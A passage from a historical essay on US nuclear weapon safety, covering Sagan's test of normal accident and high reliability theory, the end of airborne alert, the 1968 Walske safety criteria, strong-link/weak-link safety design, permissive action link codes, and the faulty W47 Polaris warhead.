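Sagan used Thule to help decide between two theories of why organizations have accidents. One is normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have serious accidents, however well people run them. In a complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot easily see. In a tightly coupled system, each event leads quickly to the next, with little chance to step in. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they are common.

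*Machine Failing* (2024), an article on software in military accidents, summarizes the part of the argument about who should be in charge. Tight coupling calls for central authority because small mishaps spread fast, but complexity calls for decisions by the people on the spot who understand the system. No organization can fully satisfy both demands. Adding backups does not solve the problem either, since each backup is another part that can interact with the rest.

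High reliability theory came from a Berkeley group led by the political scientist Todd La Porte. Bourrier (2011) reviews the group's work in *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*. The researchers studied air traffic control, flight operations on the Navy's nuclear aircraft carriers, and a California electricity company that ran a nuclear plant, according to *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, Psych Safety's summary of the group's best-known paper. These organizations handled dangerous technology and failed far less often than existing theory predicted.

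The group attributed this to leaders who put safety first, backups for people as well as equipment, constant training, and a habit of learning from errors. They also thought some organizations had avoided Perrow's problem of authority. A carrier runs by strict rank most of the time, but a junior sailor who sees a hazard on the deck can halt flight operations.

Sagan chose American nuclear weapons as a test that ought to favor the optimists. The government cared a great deal about preventing an accident, had plenty of money for backups, and could train and discipline its personnel more strictly than a civilian employer could. It also seemed to have a perfect record. Serious failures even there would count heavily against high reliability theory. He examined declassified records on the Cuban missile crisis, the Thule crash and the missile warning system.

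He found many failures. During the Cuban missile crisis, for instance, the Air Force test-launched a long-range missile as scheduled from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, while other missiles there were armed with nuclear warheads. In Montana, officers rushing to get the first Minuteman missiles ready improvised around an incomplete launch system, which weakened its protection against an unauthorized launch.

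Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this history better. Backups such as the Thule bomber had created new hazards. Learning was poor because units had reasons to hide their mistakes and the command had reasons to protect its reputation. The command's 1991 history supports his conclusion, since it repeats the mistaken claim in the 1988 history that nothing had gone wrong before Palomares.

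In his 1994 reply, *A Strawman Speaks Up*, La Porte objected that his group had never claimed that good organization makes accidents impossible. They had described how some unusually reliable organizations work, and they did not regard this as a rival prediction to Perrow's. The objection has some force, since Perrow's followers can interpret a close call as a system nearly failing, while La Porte's can interpret it as safeguards working. Both theories are also hard to refute, because a clean record never contradicts a forecast of an accident "sooner or later", and any organization that has an accident can be said not to have been highly reliable.

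Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue that high reliability researchers oversimplify the problems engineers face, and that normal accident theory is needlessly pessimistic about solving them. *Machine Failing* argues that both schools focus on the organization operating a system and neglect its designers' earlier choices. Goldsboro fits this criticism, because the cord that pulled out the bombs' safety pins worked as designed.

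The crashes give some support to each theory. The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure after Goldsboro, and no later patrol was lost to a wing that failed on its own, which looks like learning. But all five bombers crashed for different reasons, and a list of hazards drawn up after the first four would probably not have included the seat cushions that caught fire on the fifth.

Learning also depends on practice. Alert crews refueled in midair tens of thousands of times, so they had many chances to notice and correct small mistakes, much as a carrier's crew does. The engineers responsible for the bombs had only four crashes to study in seven years. High reliability theory probably describes the flying fairly well, but it is much less useful for understanding what a hydrogen bomb does in a fire.

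### Ending the flights

The United States stopped flying bombers on nuclear alert the day after the Thule crash, according to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. The yearly risk of an accidental nuclear explosion on patrol was the number of flights per year, times the chance of a crash per flight, times the chance of a nuclear explosion per crash. Ending the patrols eliminated this risk by cutting the number of flights to zero, with no change to the weapons or the other two factors.

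The command had already cut the flights once, from 12 bombers in the air at the end of 1965, just before Palomares, to three a year later. At one crash in 7,000 flights, that lowered the expected number of crashes from about 0.63 a year to 0.16. If, for illustration, one crash in 100 would have caused a nuclear explosion, the yearly risk of an explosion would have fallen from about 0.6% to 0.16%. Engineers could have reduced the risk as much by making the bombs four times less likely to explode in a crash, but they would have had no way to prove it. Cutting the flights lowered the risk by three quarters however safe the bombs were.

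The cut did little to weaken the "always" side. At the end of 1961 Strategic Air Command had 26 long-range missiles on alert and 10 B-52s in the air. Six years later it had 955 missiles on alert, most of them in hardened silos, and four B-52s in the air. According to the command's history, the two accidents alone would not have ended the program, and its cost and the arrival of missiles able to survive an attack also contributed. That is plausible, but it leaves open why the flights went on for so long, since the command already had 829 missiles on alert when it sent up the bomber that crashed at Palomares.

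Loaded bombers still waited beside runways after the patrols ended, so some accident risk remained. In December 1964, a B-58 bomber taking part in an alert exercise in Indiana had slid off an icy taxiway and caught fire, and parts of its five nuclear weapons burned. The Mark 28, the type of bomb that fell at Palomares, also remained in the arsenal, and in the mid-1970s Sandia's engineers listed it among four weapons whose safety needed urgent attention.

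## The 1968 safety limits and the redesign of US nuclear weapons

Ending the patrols did not make the bombs safer, and they still traveled by truck and cargo plane. Anyone who wanted to make the bombs safer had to decide how safe was safe enough. American officials had been trying to express that as a number since 1955, and in March 1968, less than two months after the Thule crash, they settled on limits that lasted.

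### Treating accidents like floods

In 1955 the Army's Office of Special Weapons Developments studied the floods, earthquakes and tornadoes of the previous 50 years. Its analysts matched each disaster with a nuclear explosion that would have done similar harm, and worked out how often the country had suffered disasters of each size. They reasoned that a nation that had survived these could survive accidental nuclear explosions at the same rate. Hellman, in *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report*, gives their figures, which a military report had reprinted in 1957:

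| Explosive power | Accidental explosions considered acceptable |
|---|---|
| Above 10 megatons | 1 in 100,000 years |
| 1 to 10 megatons | 1 in 20,000 years |
| 100 kilotons to 1 megaton | 1 in 3,300 years |
| 10 to 100 kilotons | 1 in 500 years |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | 1 in 125 years |
| 0.1 to 1 kiloton | 1 in 20 years |

Together, the six rates allow one accidental nuclear explosion about every 17 years, though most would be smaller than a kiloton, the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15 kilotons.

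According to the 1957 report, the public was unlikely to see things this way. People treat a flood as tragic but unavoidable, but would probably blame a nuclear accident on "irresponsible" soldiers and scientists. Hellman, a Stanford engineer, also thought the arithmetic was sloppy. He assumed that the Army wanted accidental explosions to kill no more Americans per year than natural disasters did, about 500. In that case, the top line of the table makes sense only if a single explosion would kill 50 million people, about a third of the population at the time.

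The bombs may not have met even this standard. The early study estimated a one in five chance per decade that a hydrogen bomb would go off aboard a plane, or about 1 in 45 per year. The Army's figures allowed a yearly chance of about 1 in 17,000 for all explosions above a megaton.

### The Walske criteria

By the mid-1960s the Pentagon's requirements for a new weapon typically limited the chance of a premature nuclear detonation to one in a million. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history of safety, security and control, Stevens (2001) recalls that the number had no unit.

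Carl Walske, who chaired the Military Liaison Committee, the Pentagon's link to the Atomic Energy Commission, worried about how a limit of one in a million would look. If it applied to each weapon in a stockpile of 10,000, the national risk would be about one in 100, which no official could defend. The Sandia engineers he consulted explained that they had meant the risk for one weapon in one accident. Together they kept one in a million for accidents and chose one in a billion for everyday handling, because every weapon is handled but few are ever in an accident.

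Walske sent the new limits to the Commission on 14 March 1968. With a matching rule on the conventional explosives, they became known as the Walske criteria:

- In normal environments, and before the weapon receives its prearm signal, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime.
- In abnormal environments, and before the prearm signal, it must not exceed one in a million per weapon for each accident or exposure.
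- If the conventional explosive detonates at any single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT must not exceed one in a million.

The prearm signal is the input that a weapon must receive before the rest of its firing sequence can take place. For a missile warhead, the launch itself serves as this signal. The military expects a weapon to remain fully reliable in normal environments, but only to remain safe in abnormal ones, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike. The first two limits cover failures of the weapon's components, not a crew member arming a bomb on purpose.

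The third requirement is one-point safety. A bullet, fire or crash would probably detonate the conventional explosive at one point, and the uneven push should scatter the core before a chain reaction can build. Designers could check this by detonating a weapon's explosive at one point in a nuclear test. Some designs did badly, and Stevens recalls that problems found in the 1957 test series led the government to cancel the warhead planned for its first long-range missiles. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Standards, Policy, and Criteria* (1996) also requires one-point safety to be inherent in the design, which rules out relying on an added device such as the mechanical lock that had jammed in Polaris missile warheads.

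Between a missile's launch and the final arming signal, the limit for its warhead loosens to one in 10,000. Walske told the Commission that he did not expect the new standards to add time or cost to any weapon program.

### One in a million of what?

The unit matters a great deal in a large arsenal. Take 30,000 weapons, roughly the size of the US stockpile when Walske wrote, and keep them for 25 years. Suppose that five accidents happen each year and that each involves one weapon. One in a million then has four quite different meanings:

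| Unit for "one in a million" | Chance of at least one accidental nuclear explosion in 25 years |
|---|---|
| Each weapon, each year | 53% |
| Each weapon, over its lifetime | 3% |
| Each accident | 1 in 8,000 |
| The whole arsenal, each year | 1 in 40,000 |

The country takes the one-in-a-million chance 750,000 times with the first unit and 125 times with the third. Everyday handling under Walske's stricter limit adds a one-in-a-billion risk for each of 30,000 weapon lifetimes, or about 1 in 33,000 in total. With the third unit, an arsenal that only just met both limits would therefore have about a 1 in 6,500 chance of an accidental nuclear explosion over the 25 years.

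A per-accident limit holds engineers responsible for the part of the risk that they can reduce through design. It does not restrict how many accidents commanders have, so twice as many crashes would double the risk even if every bomb met the limit.

The arguments continued after the unit was chosen. In 1972 Army officers briefed Walske on Safeguard, a system for shooting down incoming missiles, and showed him a weaker limit than his own. They explained that they had applied one in a million only to the warhead and made a separate allowance for the Army's arming equipment. Walske replied that he had meant the whole weapon, and asked whether anyone could support even the weaker figure. Stevens told him that nobody could predict how the hardware would behave in an accident. The chairman of the Army's safety committee then said that his group did not use Walske's numbers.

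### What 32 accidents prove

The Defense Department's official list for 1950 to 1980 contains 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons. Donnell notes that none of them produced even a partial nuclear detonation. The last happened in September 1980 near Damascus, Arkansas, where an Air Force repairman dropped a wrench socket into the silo of a Titan II missile. The socket fell about 70 feet, bounced and caused a leak in a fuel tank. Eight and a half hours later the vapor exploded, killing one person. Recovery crews found the warhead intact.

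By the rule of three, 32 accidents without a nuclear explosion show only that the chance of one per accident is below about 9%, at 95% confidence. That upper bound is about 90,000 times the Walske limit. Even if the weapons had been much less safe, with a one in 100 chance of a nuclear explosion in each accident, there would have been a 72% chance of no nuclear explosions in 32 accidents.

The 9% upper limit is too low, because many of the early accidents involved bombs with removable cores. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, points out that in several of them the conventional explosive detonated with no core in place, and that one aircraft was carrying two cores and no bomb. If half of the 32 accidents involved complete weapons, the upper limit rises to about 17%.

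The accidents with complete weapons also differed from one another. The five weapons aboard the B-58 that burned in Indiana went from extreme cold straight into a fire, a combination that Wolfgang says their designers had not anticipated. The fact that they survived it was no evidence that they would survive a fall or a flood.

Laboratory tests could not show that a weapon met the limits, because engineers would have had to destroy about three million copies of a part, far more than any weapon program would produce. Donnell adds that no number of tests would be enough, because nobody can list all the accidents that might happen.

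The remaining hope was to calculate the risk. Reliability engineers used fault trees, diagrams that trace how combinations of small failures could lead to a disaster, and multiplied the chances along each branch. Stevens's colleagues kept receiving analyses that put the risk of detonation at one in ten billion or less, although no data existed for the numbers that went into them. To find out what a complete analysis would take, his team drew the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches arranged much as in an early nuclear weapon. They used Sandia's fastest scientific computer to work out the ways the stove could malfunction and found far too many to examine.

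Analysis was more useful for finding particular faults. After the 1972 briefing, Sandia engineer Jack Hickman studied Sprint, one of Safeguard's two missiles. He found that a single short circuit could burn through a safety switch and set off the launch functions. The Army fixed what it could and, to address the rest, barred crews from connecting the warhead until they were about to lower the missile into its silo. This was safer but made the work harder.

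### The burned boards

In 1968 Sandia put Stevens in charge of a new department for weapon safety. He remembers the terms as something like a bet with a vice president, Jack Howard. Half a dozen people would have about two years to find a way to improve safety by orders of magnitude, or they would go back to other work. Stevens told them their answer must not depend on probability arguments. He wanted them to present physical hardware, predict how it would behave, and invite skeptics to prove the prediction wrong.

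Stan Spray, who led the group, first studied what accidents did to weapon parts. According to Donnell, earlier designers had assumed without testing that soldered joints would come apart in a fire and that a short circuit to ground would turn the weapon into a dud. Spray's group heated samples of the plastics that insulate wires and encase circuit boards. The plastics charred, and the char conducted electricity. By early 1972 the group had concluded that designers should expect short circuits between neighboring wires, in a certain range of temperatures, in every board material it had tested. A circuit diagram was therefore a poor guide to where current would flow in a burning weapon.

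The finding immediately affected the Walleye, a guided bomb that was just entering production. After a simulated electrical fault badly damaged one of its circuit boards, Sandia's managers urged the government to stop the line and recall the few finished units, and engineers then added fuses to the design.

The group showed visitors an exhibit of its ruined hardware, which became known as the burned boards. According to Weaver, the tests had brought wires from opposite sides of a warhead into contact, melted boards so that they shorted in new places, and closed switches through impact or stray signals. About 5,000 people had seen the briefing by 1990. Two early visitors were Donald Cotter, who by then held Walske's job, and General Ernest Graves, who ran the government's weapon program. Both reportedly became so angry that, in Stevens's words, their comments "defied reason".

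The exhibit showed that parts everyone had relied on could fail dangerously, but not how often they would do so in real accidents. The group stopped trying to estimate that rate.

### A bomb in a fire

Stevens says his group found the solution by asking whether a weapon in a fire would behave as they had predicted, whereas engineers had been asking how it would behave. The group could not predict how thousands of parts would char and melt, so they looked for a few parts whose behavior they could predict in almost any accident and made the weapon's safety depend on those. They had the idea by mid-1969, and it became known as Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety.

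The redesign combines three principles. The first is isolation, which means keeping stray energy away from the parts that can cause a detonation. Designers put the detonators and their firing circuit inside a sealed metal barrier, in a space called the exclusion region. The barrier needs openings so that a real order can get through, and each opening is guarded by a strong link, a switch that stays safe unless it receives a unique signal and fails safe if an accident destroys it.

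Incompatibility means choosing a signal that no accident is likely to imitate. The Mark 39 bombs at Goldsboro relied on a switch that any 28-volt current could turn. A strong link responds only to a long, specially designed pattern. The weapon does not store this pattern, so the crew sends it when arming the weapon. A wrong pattern locks the link permanently.

Inoperability means that the weapon must become permanently unable to fire before its isolation fails. Designers use a weak link for this purpose, a part that the weapon needs in order to fire and that they make to fail early in an accident.

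Suppose that a bomber crashes and one of its bombs lies in burning fuel, with a live power cable touching the casing. Within minutes the wiring outside the barrier chars, and current spreads along unintended paths. The engineers assume that the bomb's ordinary safety switch fails. The first strong link stays locked because the current reaches it as a steady voltage or a burst of noise, not as the unique signal. The second stays locked because it closes only in response to the motion of a real flight. Tests and analysis support a chance of less than one in 1,000 that each link will fail. If the failures are independent, the chance that both links fail is less than one in a million.

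A long enough fire will soften the strong links, but the weak link fails before they do. The weak link may be a capacitor that stores the charge for firing the detonators and contains a plastic film that melts at a fairly low temperature. Once the film melts, the capacitor cannot hold a charge, so current that reaches the firing circuit after the strong links fail cannot fire the detonators.

Wolfgang calls this the thermal race, and compares the weak link and strong link to an ice cream bar and a steel combination lock in the same fire. The engineer only needs to know that the ice cream will melt before the lock softens, however hot the fire is and however long it lasts. A laboratory can measure a melting point with a handful of samples. The difficult case is a fire that heats one side of the bomb much more than the other, because the strong link could then soften while the weak link was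 still cool.

Two links also make testing more practical, because a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes only about 3,000 tests to support. But the tests cannot prove that the links are independent, so designers make each link respond to a different kind of signal. In everyday handling, the ordinary switch still counts as a third barrier, and three barriers with failure rates of one in 1,000 together give the one in a billion that Walske required.

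A weapon with a weak link becomes a dud in a fire. The designers gave up very little of "always" by accepting this, because Walske's definitions no longer required a weapon to work after an accident. Heat can still set off the conventional explosive directly. If that happens, only one-point safety prevents a nuclear explosion, and the plutonium could still scatter, as it did at Palomares.

### Sixteen years of warnings

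The first weapons with the new design entered the stockpile in 1977, but thousands of older ones remained. In early 1974 Sandia's engineers had asked their top managers to support refitting the bombs most exposed to accidents on alert aircraft. They named the B28 (the Mark 28 of the Palomares accident), the B43, the B57 and the first version of the B61. Two vice presidents objected. They argued that a refit would suggest that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would soon replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. The other managers sided with them.

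In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, the vice president responsible for the bombs, wrote to General Graves recommending that the government retire or refit seven types of weapon and replace four more with new ones over the next ten years. Until then, he wanted the older weapons on alert only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". The government responded with a series of studies. Stevens considers most of the response a delaying tactic, though he was on the losing side of many of these arguments. Weaver blames the reluctance of both the Pentagon and the laboratories to make drastic and expensive changes. In 1990 only half of the stockpile had the new design.

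The SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried on runway alert, became the test case. Robert Peurifoy, the engineer behind the 1974 proposal, invited the government's Nuclear Weapons Council to a briefing in February 1988 and got no reply. Sandia's president wrote to the Energy Department the following year and also got no reply. Senator John Glenn happened to hear Peurifoy's briefing while visiting Sandia to help a colleague campaign, and offered to raise the subject with the energy secretary. In May 1990 *The Washington Post* reported that the directors of the weapons laboratories were worried. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers in June and made the ban permanent in December.

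Congress had meanwhile asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the whole stockpile. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995) summarizes their December 1990 report. New computer analysis had shown that the risk of accidental nuclear detonation was greater for some warheads than the laboratories had believed. The physicists recommended the new electrical safety design for every weapon. For weapons carried on aircraft, they also recommended insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident, and fire-resistant pits, which have a heat-resistant shell around the plutonium. They were also uneasy about the Navy's Trident II missile, because its warheads lacked the safer explosive and sat in a ring around a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate.

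### Safety per dollar

Mello, writing for an activist group critical of the weapons laboratories, accepted that the new electrical design had solved the problem of accidental firing but objected to spending billions on the next round of improvements. He drew on an estimate by the physicists Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel for the Trident base near Seattle. In a worst case, the conventional explosives in ten warheads would detonate, and the plutonium would eventually cause about 1,000 cancer deaths. Fetter and von Hippel assumed a 0.1% chance of this each year, which gives one expected death a year. Refitting the warheads with safer explosive would cost about $1 billion, or by their calculation roughly $100 million for each death avoided, compared with $20,000 to $140,000 for each life saved by cancer screening.

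The $100 million figure seems to count only about ten years of benefit. Over 30 years, the cost per death prevented would be closer to $33 million. That is still hundreds of times the cost for screening, so the objection remains strong for accidents that scatter plutonium.

Whether a refit was worth its cost is much less clear for accidents that could cause a nuclear explosion. Suppose that refitting the older bombs with strong and weak links cost $1 billion, that one accident happened every five years, and that an explosion would kill 100,000 people. If the old bombs had a one in 1,000 chance of exploding in an accident, the refit would prevent 500 expected deaths over 25 years, at $2 million each. If the chance was one in 100,000, it would prevent five, at $200 million each. Nobody could say which probability was closer to the truth, for the same reasons nobody could check the Walske limits.

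Supporters of the upgrades also thought that counting deaths left out most of the harm. A review panel led by Gordon Moe concluded in 1988 that it would be "hard to overstate" what a serious accident could do to national security. The 1957 report had already warned of one such harm, that public anger could force the military to cut back its weapon programs.

The cheapest improvements came from changing how the military handled the weapons. The Navy stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with their warheads attached. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert, and their weapons went into storage bunkers. Arms reductions retired many of the oldest designs. Drell and Peurifoy, who had both pressed for safer weapons, later argued against altering the nuclear parts of the remaining ones, because the changes would require new nuclear tests and they thought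 a worldwide test ban would do more for safety.

Participants at a 2012 workshop on the subject were mostly unworried about the safety of American warheads. Weaver thinks some vigilance is still necessary, since most engineers in the 1950s also believed their designs were safe. He adds that almost no new design work took place between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, and that the engineers who then refurbished a Trident warhead had to track down the reasons for their predecessors' choices. Accidents have not entirely stopped. In 2008 a crew checking a faulty sensor in a Wyoming missile silo found that, five days earlier, a fire had burned through cables leading to the missile. Nobody had noticed the fire at the time, and the warhead was undamaged.

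## Coded locks and the faulty Polaris warhead: when "never" threatens "always"

A weak link barely reduces the military's ability to use its weapons, because nobody expects to use a bomb that has been through a fire. Other safeguards block undamaged weapons. A permissive action link blocks a weapon until a crew enters the right code, and the lock inside the warhead of the first Polaris missiles blocked detonation until a mechanism had moved all the way to its armed position. If the code never arrives or the mechanism sticks, the weapon will not detonate even when its use is authorized.

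### Why Kennedy ordered the locks

By the early 1960s the United States had placed nuclear weapons with its allies in Europe, who supplied the aircraft and missile units while American custodians held the warheads. President Kennedy wondered whether this control "actually conformed to law", according to papers published by the National Security Archive. Officials wanted locks in case an ally seized a weapon or, in the words of one paper, somebody made "a psychotic attempt to fire one". Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for locks were under way.

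Kennedy gave the order on 6 June 1962, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). It covered every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had sent him a memo listing four things a lock might do, from easiest to hardest: stop a single deranged person, satisfy the legal requirement for American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without permission during a crisis or a battle, and make a weapon useless to a group or foreign government that had captured it.

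Wiesner thought that existing precautions already gave at least partial protection against a deranged individual. He expected the proposed locks to add to that protection, probably decisively, and to deter troops from acting on their own in a crisis or a battle. But he didn't think any available lock could stop captors who had time to work around it, unless the weapon also destroyed itself when they tried.

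He offered Kennedy five programs. The smallest, which covered the Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the allied aircraft on the quickest alert, would cost $2.9 million and take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the largest, which also included American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters, at a cost of about $23 million. Wiesner estimated it would take until August 1964. Some later accounts say the work was complete by September 1962, but that would have been three months after the order and almost two years ahead of the estimate.

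### What the lock does

The standard lock was an electromechanical switch inside the weapon that had to receive a preset number before the weapon could work. Some bombs could not easily be fitted with the switch, so technicians put a combination lock over a socket that needed an arming plug, and kept the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents if anyone broke in. The program had no lock for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for troops to carry close to the front line.

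Early switches took a four-digit code, so a thief who could try one of the 10,000 possible codes every ten seconds would need at most 28 hours. Later versions used six digits and then twelve, and shut down after a few wrong entries. If a lock allows ten attempts, the chance of guessing the code is one in 1,000 with four digits and one in 100 billion with twelve. But a rightful crew that mistypes the code too often under attack also disables its own weapon.

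### Why the military feared the codes

One fear was that the lock itself would break. The government was about to install locks that were still in development, and Wiesner reported that people had asked whether they would make the weapons less reliable. He answered that the device was simple and that most of those involved now agreed it would not reduce reliability.

The other fear was that a working lock would stay closed because no code arrived. Wiesner called this "a communication and management problem" and argued that headquarters could send the number wherever it could send the order to fire. His argument holds only if no one may fire without a new order. Suppose a message has a 90% chance of reaching a unit in wartime. If the unit must wait for an order, it has a 90% chance of being able to fire, with or without a lock. But if its commander already has permission to fire when communications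 fail, the unit can always fire without a lock, but only 90% of the time with one. President Eisenhower had given some commanders such permission in the 1950s, so their objection to the locks was reasonable.

Wiesner pointed out that the president could always release the numbers to the American custodians in the field, which would restore the weapons' earlier readiness. This would reassure the commanders, but the president would be most likely to do it in a severe crisis, when the danger of troops acting on their own is greatest. An article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, makes a similar point about limited nuclear war. Its author doubts that any command system can combine the flexibility that fighting requires with the tight control needed to prevent unauthorized launches.

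Armies can at least practice sending codes every day and count how many messages arrive, though this practice does not include the effects of nuclear explosions on radios and headquarters.

### The Minuteman codes

Kennedy's order did not cover weapons outside NATO commands, so it left out the Strategic Air Command's missiles in the United States and most of its bombers. General Horace Wade, who had served under General Power, later said he used to worry about how many weapons Power could launch on his own. In August 1963 the government postponed a decision on locks for the new Minuteman missiles pending a feasibility study, according to the catalog entry for the United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

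Minuteman launch centers eventually got a panel that needed an eight-digit code. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command who had been a Minuteman launch officer from 1972 to 1974, reported in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004) that the Strategic Air Command had set the code to eight zeros. He wrote that the command cared more about being able to launch quickly in a war than about preventing an unauthorized launch. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who had wanted the locks, was outraged when Blair told him about the zeros 40 years later.

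Congress asked the Air Force about this a decade after Blair's essay. The Air Force replied that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) responded by quoting a June 1973 Minuteman manual, which states that the code switches "will be set at 00000000" under normal conditions. That describes only the peacetime setting, and a crew could in principle have dialed in a secret code when war came, but Blair adds that the launch checklist had no step for entering one. A crew member just turned a switch next to the digits. The March 1978 manual does include a step for entering a code, because the command had replaced the panels in 1977.

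The best evidence is the command's own history for 1977, which Blair quotes. It describes the new panels as a way to end each launch center's "independent launch capability" by removing the code from the center, so that it would arrive with the launch order instead. The passage does not mention zeros, but it establishes that until 1977 crews had everything they needed to launch. The Air Force's denial may be literally true, since no crew has launched a Minuteman in war, but it does not address Blair's main charge.

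The missing code did not let one officer start a war, because two people in a launch center had to turn their keys together, and a crew in another center normally had to do the same. Blair says crews often broke the two-person rule by sleeping on duty. According to the command's history, the command wanted to let one crew member sleep while the other kept watch, and it needed the new panel to make that safe. Blair says the command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. If he is right, staffing costs were the reason the Minuteman force got a real coded lock, 15 years after Kennedy's order.

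The Navy held out longest against coded locks, and until the mid-1990s its missile submarines could launch without a code from outside. They relied on the captain and several of the crew to agree that an order was genuine. Submerged submarines are hard to reach by radio, so requiring a code from shore would have threatened "always" more than it did for missiles on land. The submarines also had less need for locks, because it is very hard for a thief or a mob to get aboard.

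### How other countries have chosen

In the 1950s, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter, whom Narang and Sagan quote, wanted American forces to be more alert, dispersed and mobile so that they could survive a surprise attack. He accepted that this would increase, to a smaller extent, the risk of an unintended war. The pressure to accept this risk is greater for a country with few weapons, since a rival could hope to destroy them all. Narang and Sagan think that Pakistan may fear this from India, and North Korea from the United States, and that either could feel pushed to use its weapons early in a crisis rather than lose them.

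British submarine crews can fire without a code from shore. They could therefore still retaliate if London were destroyed, but the government has to trust them. Russia has protected its ability to retaliate with a system called Perimetr, which Lewis and Tertrais distinguish from the fully automatic "Dead Hand" that Soviet planners considered but never built. Someone has to switch Perimetr on, and a person still takes part in the decision to launch.

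Pakistan is believed to have developed its own coded locks. American officials considered sharing theirs but decided that the law did not allow it, and the Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden way to disable their weapons. Foreign locks did keep Ukraine from using the nuclear weapons left on its soil when the Soviet Union broke up. They made up the third-largest arsenal in the world, but Russia controlled the codes. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give the weapons up.

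Countries also differ in how many people take part in the decision to fire. Lewis and Tertrais found that Britain, India, Pakistan and Israel expect a prime minister to consult colleagues, while the United States, France and Russia leave the decision to one person. China's practice seems to have been collective, though that may have changed under Xi Jinping. Lewis and Tertrais found no evidence that adversaries think collective deciders are less likely to retaliate. If adversaries don't think so, requiring consultation makes a reckless order less likely without weakening deterrence much. Lewis and Tertrais recommend that Congress require the president to hear from senior officials, without giving them a veto.

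### The lock inside the Polaris warhead

The Navy's submarines could fire without a code, but for a time many of their warheads would not have exploded. The fault was in the W47, the warhead for the Polaris missile, which went to sea in 1960. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) give the fullest official account in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*, which came from Lawrence Livermore, the California laboratory that designed the warhead. They explain that Livermore had been unable to make the W47 one-point safe before the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958. Without test explosions, the designers could not develop a core whose shape and materials made it safe, so they added a mechanical safing device that had to move out of the way before the warhead could produce a nuclear explosion.

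Unofficial histories describe the device as a wire of neutron-absorbing metal that was packed into the hollow core and pulled out by a small motor when the warhead armed itself. Neutrons drive a chain reaction, so an accidental blast could not start one while the wire was in place. Other weapons had used mechanical safing without trouble, and the designers had "every confidence" in this device.

The mechanism then corroded. When engineers checked a sample of warheads, they found many in which it would not finish its arming movement. Miller and colleagues conclude that "a large fraction" of the W47s would have been duds, and that the number was rising as the warheads aged. Popular histories often say that three-quarters of one version were defective in 1966. Livermore's unclassified report contains no percentage, and "a large fraction" could mean three-quarters or a good deal less. The report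 also gives no dates for the discovery or the repair, so it is uncertain how long the Navy went to sea with the faulty warheads.

The engineers found no practical way to repair the mechanism, so they replaced the warhead's whole first stage with one already known to be one-point safe. They certified the new combination in a nuclear test, which was possible because testing had resumed in 1961. The W47's nuclear material also corroded, which led the Navy to withdraw the worst-affected warheads, and one of its parts was vulnerable to the effects of antimissile defenses.

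### A successful shot

In the meantime, the Navy had tested a live W47. In May 1962, in a test called Frigate Bird, the submarine *Ethan Allen* launched a Polaris missile carrying the warhead about 1,100 miles across the Pacific. The crew of a second submarine recorded the 600-kiloton explosion through a periscope. According to The National Interest's *The U.S. Military's Worst Fear*, this is the only time the United States has tested a strategic missile from launch to nuclear explosion.

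Frigate Bird showed that the missile, the warhead and the crew could work together, but it gave little evidence of how often they would. If half of all W47s had been duds that day, the test would still have had an even chance of success. Because it tested only one young warhead, it also could not reveal a fault that developed with age, and the fleet's warheads kept getting older.

Opening a few warheads is a much better way to find a common fault than a rare one. If half the warheads are duds, checking five will reveal at least one dud 97% of the time, but if only 1% are faulty, checking five will miss the fault 95% of the time. Inspectors also have to know which parts to check and keep sampling as the weapons age.

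### Who pays for a safety measure, and when

Like the W47, the W52, a warhead for an Army missile, lost reliability because of a safety measure. In 1959 two accidental explosions killed six people at Los Alamos, the other American laboratory that designed nuclear weapons. Both involved the type of conventional explosive planned for the W52. Los Alamos switched to a less sensitive explosive, checked the new design with calculations and nonnuclear experiments, and sent it into service in April 1962. When the laboratory later fired one in a nuclear test, it produced only a fraction of its expected power, too little to be militarily useful. Los Alamos successfully tested a corrected design within three months.

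The same conflict arose with the B28 bomb. Soon after the United States suspended nuclear testing in 1958, scientists realized that earlier tests of the bomb's one-point safety had not covered the worst case. The government slowed production sharply and paused Strategic Air Command missions in Europe during a period of high tension, until weapon scientists used data from an earlier nuclear test to move production to a safer design. Commanders knew they had lost the use of the bomb for a time and could plan around the gap, which they could not do with the W47 or the W52 because those warheads seemed ready until someone checked them.

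Livermore had a reason to emphasize these failures, since its report argued against further limits on nuclear testing. Critics replied that the weapons failed because the laboratories had fielded them without enough tests. Both sides have a point about the W47. A thorough test program would probably have produced a safe core and made the device unnecessary, but testing new warheads would not have revealed that the device would corrode years later. Miller and colleagues say that budgets usually allowed fewer than ten nuclear tests of a design over its life, and that no weapon can be "thoroughly tested". Since 1992 the laboratories have had to assess the arsenal without nuclear tests.

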